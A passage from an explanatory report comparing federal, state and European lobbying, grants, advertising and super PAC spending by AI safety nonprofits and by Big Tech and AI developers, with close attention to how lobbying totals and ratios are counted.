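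ARI's requests are broader and milder. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 under Method A for July to September 2024 and gave its subject as the "responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". It also lobbied on the annual bill that funds the Commerce Department. Its two lobbyists were Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, who had worked at the White House budget office. The group later lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, and on the 2025 tax and spending bill. In January 2026 it added another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, whose two lobbyists had never worked in Congress.

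ARI's inclusion on this list is debatable, since Legis1 places it between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of extinction. Without ARI, the estimate falls from about $1 million to about $310,000 for 2024, and from about $1.5 million to about $340,000 for 2025. Readers therefore need to know whether a quoted total for "AI safety lobbying" includes ARI.

The AI Policy Network clearly belongs among the AI safety nonprofits. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* describes it as a social welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), and puts the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol's income from it at $130,000 over four filings. The firm's lobbyists include Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The network began lobbying in 2025 on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), testing advanced systems and stopping dangerous capabilities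 from spreading.

A lobbying report signed in July 2026 appears to be the network's, since it has the same lobbyists and the same unusual wording about "uncontrolled superintelligence". Its requests include money for research on keeping AI systems under human control, a permanent legal basis for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and a long list of bills on chip exports. The report lists the same seven lobbyists, two of them former members of the House, under each of its four subject headings. A database that credits the full amount to each lobbyist would count it seven times.

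Steinhauser's group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, registered to lobby in October 2025, with Steinhauser as one of its three lobbyists. Its report for the last quarter of 2025 lists the annual defence bill, several bills on chip sales, the GUARD Act and a bill on AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic also lobbied on one of the chip bills, the GAIN AI Act. The word "Action" in the group's name suggests that it is the lobbying affiliate of a charity.

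A complete list is hard to draw up because searching for the well-known safety groups by name misses smaller entries. One is the American Security Fund, a client of the lobbying firm Allegiance Strategies, which describes it as a "nonprofit advocating for artificial intelligence safety and biosecurity".

A search for the AI safety movement's donors finds the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, but the fund's lobbying may have nothing to do with AI. It shares its name with Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds work in other fields. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 and with the same four lobbyists from the fund and the firm Kyle House Group. Neither report lists a subject. The two may record the same money, once as the fund's expense and once as the firm's income, or one may amend the other. None of this money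 should be included in a total for AI safety until someone establishes what the lobbying was about.

### Lobbying as a share of whole budgets

A nonprofit's tax returns show its total income and spending, which are much larger than the sums in its lobbying reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's returns are the most useful because they cover its first two years.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
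| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |

The 2023 column comes from Cause IQ, and the 2024 column comes from Siviq, a site that publishes nonprofits' finances. In 2023 the fund had two employees and existed for only half the year. It reported spending nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter, about 70 percent of its total spending for the year.

By 2024, lobbying probably made up a much smaller share of the fund's expenses. At the same pace as before, the fund would have spent about $400,000 on lobbying that year, or a sixth of its expenses, though the actual amount could be well above or below that. The fund also does policy research, holds workshops and conferences, and works on state legislation.

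A critic could accurately call the fund a $2.4 million advocacy organisation, while a supporter could point out that it reported only a fraction of that as federal lobbying. Companies' lobbying totals also leave out most of what they spend on policy research and public relations, so comparing a nonprofit's whole budget with a company's lobbying total would be unfair.

Some of these groups were new. ARI's first return covers 2023, when it raised $501,673, spent $23,064 and had no employees, according to Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. In one quarter of 2024, it spent ten times as much on lobbying as it had spent on everything in 2023.

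### How the Center for AI Policy worked, and why it closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked Congress for more than any of the groups that outlasted it. It drafted a bill that would require permits for "high-risk" AI systems, make developers liable for severe harms, and let regulators pause projects in a clear emergency. Independent auditors would evaluate the most advanced models before the government licensed them, and a new office would update the technical thresholds as AI changed. CAIP estimated that the bill would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year.

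The Center for AI Policy's lobbying reports contain almost none of this. Nearly all of them give the same one-line description, about mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced general-purpose AI. The only bill they mention is the AI Labeling Act of 2023, sponsored by Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*.

CAIP's daily work was mostly meetings. Its staff counted more than 400 with congressional offices in two years, and its total reported lobbying spending was less than half a million dollars. Green-Lowe, the executive director, estimated that an average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so much of the job was persuading people that the subject deserved their time. CAIP also held eight briefings, which reached over 150 staffers, and a one-day event where safety researchers demonstrated dangerous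 uses of AI to members of Congress and their aides.

Since no one expected Congress to pass a licensing law soon, CAIP also worked on smaller measures. Its 2025 plan focused on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and requiring developers to plan for the risks of their most advanced models. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Its staff say that congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power, but concede that they don't really know how much difference the organisation made. These claims have little independent support, and an office that accepted an edit may have been planning something similar anyway.

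CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025, but this could not have been predicted from its lobbying reports. It reported spending about $78,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of that year, roughly its quarterly average for 2024.

Former staff partly blame the funders. They estimate that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and that AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate. Research is safer to fund because a bad paper usually just wastes money, while bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or lock in a poor law. Some funders also worried that a weak group would use up the little time congressional offices have for the subject. CAIP's defenders answer that one good meeting makes an office more willing to take the next, and that AI was going to become a partisan issue anyway.

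Tax law also prevents many foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities) and corporate matching schemes from giving to a 501(c)(4). The former staff estimate that this excludes about 38 percent of American giving.

CAIP also made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. People who knew the funders said these failings mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy, and at least one former employee gave the failings more weight after hearing this.

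The other groups' finances at least partly support that view. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund faced the same tax rules and many of the same donors, yet its revenue grew fivefold in 2024 and it ended the year with almost $1.9 million in cash. ARI was paying several outside firms, and the AI Policy Network started lobbying the year CAIP closed. Funders were clearly willing to pay for some AI safety lobbying.

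Donors may still have been unwilling to fund the kind of lobbying that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did. Its former staff said after it closed that no other advocacy group was promoting legislation on the scale of its licensing bill. The AI Policy Network warns Congress about superintelligence as starkly as CAIP did, but the bills it supports would require much less. The financial records don't show whether donors objected to the licensing plan or to the way CAIP was run. CAIP was spending about $300,000 a year on lobbying and had no reserve, so it shut down when a few funders declined to renew their support.

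## How large is the gap in lobbying on AI?

In 2025 the five Big Tech companies reported spending about 45 times as much on federal lobbying as the AI safety nonprofits for which figures exist. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending a little over three times as much as those nonprofits. Both ratios are consistent with the filings, so people can make the gap look large or small by choosing which one to cite.

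The 45-to-1 ratio covers all of Big Tech's lobbying, including on taxes, app stores and satellite communications. Three groups have tried to isolate the AI portion. OpenSecrets counts the organisations that mention AI in their reports, Bloomberg Government adds up fees to lobbying firms, and Public Citizen counts lobbyists. None of them can determine how much anyone spent on AI lobbying, because each filing gives one dollar amount for all its subjects.

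### Counting organisations

OpenSecrets counts the organisations whose lobbying reports mention "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It found 158 in 2022 and 451 in 2023, according to Henshall's TIME article *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024). The count rose to 648 in 2024 and 774 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which republishes an OpenSecrets analysis. Later articles give slightly higher numbers for 2023, probably because some organisations file late. For example, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives 460.

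These figures count OpenAI once, as they do Yale, the civil rights group NAACP, the Center for AI Policy and Visa, which began mentioning AI in 2023. The count therefore includes organizations on both sides of the argument over AI safety and a great many that have no part in it.

Some of the growth is also old work under a new name. Lockheed Martin's lobbying on defence spending put AI in the same line as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 aircraft, as Truthout notes. Two congressional staffers told TIME that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that AI now came up far more often. (The forum user Espiritdescali reposted the article in full.)

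The search misses organisations that lobby on AI without using either term. Public Citizen, which also searches for mentions of data centres and autonomous vehicles, found more than 1,000 clients in 2025.

Converting a count like this into dollars makes the overcount much worse. Health, finance, insurance and property firms that mentioned AI in 2025 spent a combined $503 million on lobbying of all kinds. If a drug company lobbied on Medicare prices all year but mentioned AI in one report, its entire lobbying budget is included in that total.

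### Adding up fees

The figure of almost $130 million for 2025 comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. It is the total income that lobbying firms reported on filings containing any of several dozen keywords. These include "AI" and "machine learning", but also "big data", "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses". If a filing covers five subjects and only one matches, the whole fee still goes into the total.

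In the other direction, the method leaves out all in-house lobbying. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, gives fees to outside firms for the first quarter of 2026, which makes it possible to see how much this matters:

| First quarter 2026 | AI-related fees to outside firms | Company's own reported total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $772,000 | about $2.4m | 32% |
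| Anthropic | $490,000 | $1.56m | 31% |
| OpenAI | $330,000 | about $1.02m | 32% |

The method misses more than two-thirds of the lobbying by Anthropic and OpenAI, whose business is AI, but none of the lobbying by a small company that hires one outside firm and has no lobbyists of its own. It therefore makes small clients look more important than they are.

The $130 million also includes a lot of money from AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside firms more than Anthropic did. Both represent copyright owners, and AI companies face dozens of lawsuits over training on copyrighted work. Dividing $130 million by what the safety nonprofits spent would count the music business's lobbying, and any fees the nonprofits paid to lobbying firms, as AI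 industry spending.

Other AI-related lobbying has little to do with regulating AI, because the client just wants to sell something. Coretsu, a startup that makes AI tools for government, paid five firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other client except Microsoft. Its founder said the aim was to make Washington "smarter, faster, and more efficient for taxpayers".

Bloomberg Government's quarterly figures don't form a consistent series, either. It called the $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025 a record. Oprysko, also using a Bloomberg Government analysis, put the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, 36 percent above a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the later "record". The search or the data must have changed between the two analyses, so the apparent jump of more than 40 percent in one quarter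 may not have happened.

### Counting lobbyists

Public Citizen found 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. That is 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. About 90 percent of them were included because they mentioned AI itself. One lobbyist may work for several clients, so Public Citizen also counted lobbyist-client pairs and found 6,110. Companies and their trade groups account for 5,016 of these pairs, or 82 percent, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the other 1,094.

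The count includes any lobbyist with at least one mention of AI in the year. Moore (2026) wrote in *AI Boom on K Street* that more than one in four federal lobbyists "are now pushing AI-related agendas", which overstates the data. Public Citizen says that AI was at least some part of these lobbyists' portfolios.

Its table of clients shows why the difference matters. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than Amazon with 48, Google with 45 or Nvidia with 28. Intuit is unlikely to care more about AI policy than Nvidia does, but it has a large lobbying team, and many of the team's filings mention AI.

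Keyword searches also undercount lobbying. Public Citizen points out that a filer who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been lobbying on data centres, and its search would miss that filing.

Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.3 billion. The $130 million in AI-related fees is about 2.5 percent of that, while Public Citizen's head count suggests a share of 26 percent. The 26 percent is too high because it counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else. The 2.5 percent could be too low because it compares outside fees alone with a total that includes in-house lobbying. The true share could be almost anywhere between the two.

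The 82 percent corporate share includes Netflix, the American Hospital Association and the drug industry's trade group, so it doesn't measure opposition to AI regulation. The earlier edition, Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, sorted clients by industry and found that technology companies accounted for 20 percent of the pairs in 2023. It put the corporate share that year at 85 percent, using a slightly narrower search, so the share has hardly changed while the number of lobbyists on both sides has grown.

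### The $957 million comparison

The most lopsided published ratio, about 1,000 to 1, comes from *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an essay in The Technoskeptic, a magazine critical of technology. The essay responds to press coverage of the safety groups' first lobbying registrations. Two groups had each spent about $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023, and the author multiplies their combined spending by four to get $800,000 a year. Adding roughly $150,000 for the Future of Life Institute gives $950,000. The essay compares this with the $957 million that it says "AI cheerleaders" spent on lobbying that year.

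The author concedes that technology companies also lobby on other issues, and assumes that a fifth of the $957 million went to AI. That gives $191 million and a ratio of about 200 to 1. The arithmetic is right, but the author misunderstands what the $957 million represents.

The number comes from an OpenSecrets analysis for the broadcaster CNBC. As Public Citizen explains, it covers all lobbying spending, on any issue, by every organisation that lobbied on AI in 2023. It presumably includes spending by the country's largest trade union federation, several universities and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had more AI lobbyists than any other client that year. The safety groups also lobbied on AI in 2023, so their spending is counted on both sides of the comparison. The misreading is understandable, given how the figure was reported. IT World Canada's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions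 about AI* described the money as spent "on issues including technology and AI", which is true but makes it sound like spending by the technology industry.

Nothing in the filings supports the one-fifth share, and the author doesn't claim it does. The share is meant to be deliberately low. It may be low for Google, but it is probably far too high for a hospital chain or an insurer, and organisations like those account for much of the $957 million.

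The essay is also harder on its own side than it needed to be, since it credits the safety groups with a full year of lobbying when they had only just started. A fairer test takes a single quarter. The five Big Tech companies reported $16.5 million for July to September 2023, and the essay's estimate for the safety groups comes to $237,500 a quarter:

- 16.5 ÷ 0.2375 = 69 to 1 for lobbying on all subjects
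- (16.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.2375 = 14 to 1 if a fifth of Big Tech's lobbying was about AI

The figures cover adjacent quarters, but that hardly matters here. If the essay's own assumption is kept and the $957 million is replaced with Big Tech's actual lobbying spending, the ratio falls from 200:1 to 14:1.

### Five to one, or ten to one

A much smaller estimate appears in the TIME article. Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Henshall that big tech would be outspending civil society "by five to one, ten to one". This was an impression he gave in an interview, not a calculation. His "civil society" includes academia and "all sorts of different people", which people who repeat the estimate may leave out.

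That makes the estimate plausible. Big Tech reported about $81 million in 2025, so a ratio of five or ten to one would put civil society at between $8 million and $16 million. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which works on biased algorithms and surveillance among many other issues, reported $1.8 million, according to Truthout. A few dozen unions, universities and advocacy groups could easily make up the rest. Public Citizen's pairs give a similar ratio of 4.6 to 1 (5,016 ÷ 1,094), although they count people instead of money and cover every industry instead of just Big Tech.

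But the estimate is a poor guide to spending by AI safety nonprofits, which are a small part of civil society. The same article reports that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000. The four companies together outspent the fund by at least 500 to 1, though the fund had only just begun to lobby. Chaudhry's ratio and the essay's 1,000 to 1 both date from around early 2024, and they differ mostly because one includes universities among opponents of Big Tech and the other among "AI cheerleaders".

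### The 299 lobbyists

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that four companies had employed 299 federal lobbyists the year before, with 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. He was answering the argument that safety advocates should keep quiet to avoid provoking opposition. He said that with so many lobbyists watching Congress, no serious safety bill could get through unnoticed, so keeping quiet would gain nothing. He also said that most of the 299 would have jobs even if nobody lobbied for AI safety, because the companies need them for fights over copyright, electricity and privacy.

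A commenter objected to comparing 299 corporate lobbyists with scrappy safety groups. Several lobbyists at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024. Outside lobbyists have many clients and rarely work on only one cause, and firms often register anyone who does outreach for a client, even when the law doesn't require it. The commenter's impression, which might be out of date, was that the teams working specifically on the most advanced AI were more evenly matched than the number suggests.

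Green-Lowe agreed that head counts measure influence badly. He said the figure of 299 showed only how many people might spot a bill. He would rather have compared total spending on lobbyists, advertising, public relations and campaign donations. He didn't have those figures for the companies but was confident that the industry's total was much higher.

I think the number supports his argument, but not the one that other people might want to make with it.

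Public Citizen's table for 2025 lists 148 AI lobbyists for Amazon, Google and Meta, about half of the 281 that Green-Lowe counted at the same companies a year earlier. Even those 148 also lobbied on other subjects.

A newer count has the same limits. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, 30 of whom work for firms that represent two or more of the six companies. The companies disagree about chip exports and state AI laws, so their lobbyists don't form a single bloc.

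### The ratio for 2025

To calculate a ratio for 2025, the safety side's total is harder to establish than the industry's. The previous estimate of about $1.5 million left out the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Longterm Wiki lists $420,000 for the fund that year, combining an in-house total of $310,000 with $110,000 for the firm Michael Best. The in-house total should already include the firm's fee, so $310,000 is the better figure, but it is uncertain because the wiki's automated check marked the record "unverifiable".

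| Safety nonprofit | 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $1.14m | Lower running total, minus estimated 2024 spending |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0.31m | In-house figure, unverified |
| AI Policy Network | $0.26m | First three quarters |
| Center for AI Policy | $0.08m | First quarter, then closed |
| Sum | $1.79m | |

A deliberately high estimate of $3.0 million adds back the $980,000 in outside fees that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has probably already counted, Michael Best's $110,000, and $125,000 for the Future of Life Institute, based on its past average. Most of the added money is probably counted twice, but it allows for groups with no figures, such as Encode and ControlAI.

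Big Tech's lobbying spending is easier to add up. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft reported $70.9 million between them. Apple spent $2.5 million in the third quarter and $2.7 million in the fourth, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). At that rate, Apple would spend $10.4 million in a full year, which would bring the total for the five companies to $81.3 million.

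Nobody knows what share of this went to AI, so the table tries three.

| Industry lobbying counted | Amount | Safety side at $1.8m | Safety side at $3.0m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Tech, all subjects | $81.3m | 81.3 ÷ 1.8 = 45 | 81.3 ÷ 3.0 = 27 |
| Big Tech, if half is AI | $40.7m | 40.7 ÷ 1.8 = 23 | 40.7 ÷ 3.0 = 14 |
| Big Tech, if a fifth is AI | $16.3m | 16.3 ÷ 1.8 = 9 | 16.3 ÷ 3.0 = 5 |
| Big Tech, if a tenth is AI | $8.1m | 8.1 ÷ 1.8 = 4.5 | 8.1 ÷ 3.0 = 2.7 |
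| OpenAI and Anthropic, all subjects | $6.1m | 6.1 ÷ 1.8 = 3.4 | 6.1 ÷ 3.0 = 2.0 |

The assumed share heavily affects the size of the gap, but not which side spends more. Big Tech's AI lobbying would match the safety groups' total only if AI made up 2.2 percent of the five companies' lobbying spending, or 3.7 percent on the high estimate. A share that low is very unlikely, since Google alone lobbied on at least a dozen bills about AI and children's online safety in the last quarter of 2025.

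Leaving out ARI, whose requests are milder than the other groups', changes the ratios more than settling any dispute about double counting would. The safety side's spending falls to $0.65 million, and the ratios become 125 to 1 for all of Big Tech's lobbying, 25 to 1 for a fifth of it, and 9 to 1 for the two AI developers.

### Who belongs on which side?

In all these ratios, industry money is one side and nonprofit money is the other, but companies that lobby on AI don't necessarily oppose safety rules, and some have asked for them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for a federal licensing regime and a new agency for powerful AI, which is close to what the Center for AI Policy wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported broad regulation when he came to Washington, though Axios reported in January 2026 that the company was now trying to avoid it.

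Congressional staffers and advocates told Henshall that companies which support regulation in public tend to push for permissive or voluntary rules in private. Most of these sources were anonymous, and some of them lobby against the companies. Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, was less critical in the same article. He said most companies try to help with national security and competitiveness while also considering their profits. The filings don't record companies' positions, so they can't be used to check either account.

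OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund shared a lobbying firm. Each paid its own fees, so the overlap doesn't distort a ratio of spending, but it does distort a count of lobbyists because the same person appears on both sides. It also suggests that at least some lobbyists saw no conflict between the two clients in 2024.

Anthropic is the hardest to place on either side. It opposed the ban on state AI laws, backed a safety bill in Illinois, and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That donation isn't lobbying and isn't included in any of these sums, but it is good evidence of what the company wants. Some of Anthropic's lobbying only serves its own business, however, so counting its whole lobbying budget as safety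 spending would overstate the safety side. Leaving the whole budget in the industry total also overstates the opposition.

The next table therefore gives the ratio three ways, with the safety nonprofits' spending at $1.8 million. It first counts Anthropic's $3.1 million as industry money, then leaves it out, and then counts it as safety money, which raises the safety total to $4.9 million.

| Industry lobbying counted | Anthropic with industry | Anthropic left out | Anthropic with safety groups |
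|---|---|---|---|
| Big Tech and AI developers, all subjects | 87.4 ÷ 1.8 = 49 | 84.3 ÷ 1.8 = 47 | 84.3 ÷ 4.9 = 17 |
| A fifth of Big Tech's lobbying, plus AI developers | 22.4 ÷ 1.8 = 12 | 19.3 ÷ 1.8 = 11 | 19.3 ÷ 4.9 = 4 |
| AI developers only | 6.1 ÷ 1.8 = 3.4 | 3.0 ÷ 1.8 = 1.7 | 3.0 ÷ 4.9 = 0.6 |

Leaving Anthropic out makes little difference unless the comparison covers only AI developers. Moving Anthropic to the safety side cuts every ratio by more than 60 percent, and in the last row the safety side then outspends OpenAI by 1.6 to 1. Someone could honestly publish a ratio of industry to safety spending of either 49 to 1 or 0.6 to 1 for the same year.

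This choice matters more in 2026. On the narrower company figures, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent eight times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined in 2025, and about four times as much in the second quarter of 2026. The three companies spent $12.25 million that quarter by Axios's figures, while Quartz (2026) gives $3.17 million for the two developers. Anthropic spent $1.97 million of that $3.17 million, or 62 percent, up from about half in 2025.

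## What spending do federal lobbying reports leave out?

Federal lobbying reports include none of the money raised by Leading the Future, which took in about $77 million between August 2025 and October 2026. That is nearly as much as the five Big Tech companies reported spending on federal lobbying in all of 2025. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The reports also leave out grants and European lobbying, and many leave out state lobbying and advertising.

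### State and European lobbying

Much of the AI safety lobbying outside Washington focused on three state bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. California's SB 53 (2025) dealt with publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, addresses similar issues.

California requires organisations that employ or hire lobbyists to report every quarter. They list the bills they lobbied on but, as in federal reports, give one total that isn't broken down by bill. In the summer of 2024, for example, Google objected to SB 1047 and fought a bill that would have made online platforms pay news publishers. Its total for that quarter covers both bills and all its other state lobbying.

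If a group lobbied on only one bill, its whole lobbying total belongs to that bill. Google's California total also includes lobbying on other matters, which makes it hard to compare the two sides' spending on SB 1047. Counting all of it makes the estimate for Google's side much too high, and leaving Google out makes it much too low.

Readers also can't tell the filer's position from the bill number. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

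Companies that use Method C include state lobbying in their federal totals, so adding their California totals counts that money twice. This does not happen with companies that use Method A, such as Anthropic.

In New York, lobbyists report every two months and their clients report twice a year. The filings name bills and show what each client paid. If a client hired a firm only for the RAISE Act, the fee is a usable figure for spending on that bill, but a large company's retainer usually covers other work too. New York also requires some organisations that spend heavily on lobbying there to name their larger funders, which the federal form does not require.

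The European Union's Transparency Register is less precise. Companies report their estimated annual lobbying costs as a range and list the laws they lobby on without dividing the cost among them. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from these entries that the digital industry spends €151 million a year, about a third more than in 2023. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. These sums cover lobbying on competition, privacy and online content as well as the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

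Organisations that don't represent commercial interests declare their whole budget and main funders instead of their lobbying costs, so there is no matching total for safety nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute lobbied on the AI Act, but its declared budget can't fairly be compared with Meta's declared lobbying costs.

### Grants for research and policy work

Donors who worry about AI risk spend far more on grants than safety nonprofits spend on lobbying. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, for work on AI and biosecurity. That is over eight times what the safety nonprofits with known figures reported for federal lobbying in 2025. In 2019 Coefficient Giving also gave $55 million to found the Center for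 Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million. Their price was volatile, so the institute could not count on selling them for that much. The roughly $500,000 it has spent on federal lobbying since 2020 is less than a thousandth of the gift's stated value.

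Companies also pay for research. Google announced a $20 million fund in 2023 for think tanks and universities studying AI, and OpenAI announced $50 million in 2025 for a group of research institutions, partly in computing power and access to its models. Lobbying reports also leave out the part of companies' trade association dues that doesn't pay for lobbying.

No complete total exists for either side. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, and company foundations list theirs on tax returns, but a company that gives directly to a university or think tank does not have to publish a list. This makes the safety side's grants easier to add up, so a comparison based on public records will probably make its share look too large.

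Much of this money does not fund lobbying under any reasonable definition. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research involving experiments on models. Some of the money is also hard to assign to one side. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research with several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to AI safety groups.

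The dispute is about funding for policy research. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, a few months after the Coefficient Giving grants. Critics see this as a donor paying for influence without registering a lobbyist. Others say officials need technical help and providing it is a policy institute's ordinary work.

Under the tax code, helping with an executive order isn't lobbying, because an executive order isn't legislation. RAND therefore doesn't have to report such help as lobbying, whether or not the grant influenced policy.

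Any test for counting a grant as advocacy should apply to companies too. If the grant to RAND counts because RAND's research favoured rules that the donor wanted, then Google's grants to think tanks count whenever the research favours rules that Google wants. Deciding whether a grant counts would require reading the research and checking who chose the questions, since neither can be judged from the grant's size.

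How governance research is classified also affects the estimate by former Center for AI Policy staff that advocacy gets less than 3 percent of AI safety funding. With three governance researchers for every advocate, and similar costs for each, counting the research as advocacy could quadruple that share.

### Advertising and journalism

An issue advertisement argues for a policy without telling people how to vote. Its cost generally doesn't count as campaign spending, and groups that use Method A also leave it out of their lobbying reports.

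Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not have to disclose its donors. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. According to the *Leading the Future* page of Molly White's spending tracker at Citation Needed, Build American AI also does "grassroots" organising and presents the industry's agenda as having broad public support.

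The safety side may have more money for this kind of work. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections. An Anthropic spokesperson said the gift was for educating the public on AI policy and promoting safe AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says the company's gifts to the group carry the same restriction.

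Anthropic's $40 million is four times the budget Build American AI announced for its campaign, but the two numbers measure different things. Public education can include polling, events and staff as well as advertising, and Build American AI may have spent more than it announced. Another nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and also keeps its donors private.

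Election advertising is easier to trace, but the advertisements often don't mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters they could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an AI super PAC ran an advertisement calling a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior". The safety side did much the same. Its network backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an advertisement for her that relied on praise from President Trump. Searching advertisements for the word "AI" would therefore miss much of this spending.

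Donors on both sides also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Coefficient Giving, pays early-career reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project in 2023 to help local newsrooms use AI. Whether either programme is advocacy depends on how much control the donor has over the coverage, and a grant total doesn't show that.

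Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the news site that reported the restriction on Anthropic's gift. The connection is relevant because the site's election tracker is one of the best sources on super PAC money. But the tracker's figures come from official filings, and the site has criticised the safety network's secrecy.

### Leading the Future

The Federal Election Commission publishes the donors, transfers and spending of federal super PACs. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its lead committee collects the money and passes most of it to two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones.

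The table shows the lead committee's finances in millions of dollars from its launch in August 2025. The money paid out includes transfers to its affiliates.

| Up to | Raised | Paid out | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 50.31 | 11.04 | 39.27 |
| 31 March 2026 | 75.54 | 24.39 | 51.14 |
| 30 June 2026 | – | – | 31.5 |
| 14 October 2026 | 75.98 | 52.16 | 23.82 |

The first row comes from the committee's own report (Leading the Future, 2026) and the second from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The June balance comes from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and the October figures come from Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

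Fundraising nearly stopped after March, and the lead committee raised only about $440,000 in the next six and a half months. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees revolted.

Four people provided nearly all of the $76 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The Brockmans' donations were personal, though some trackers list them under OpenAI because Brockman works there.

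These donors also gave to other causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving for the cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million. More than half of the first sum and half of the second went to recipients other than Leading the Future, so the totals shouldn't be quoted as spending on AI policy.

Double counting is a problem here too. The lead committee had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which report their own spending.

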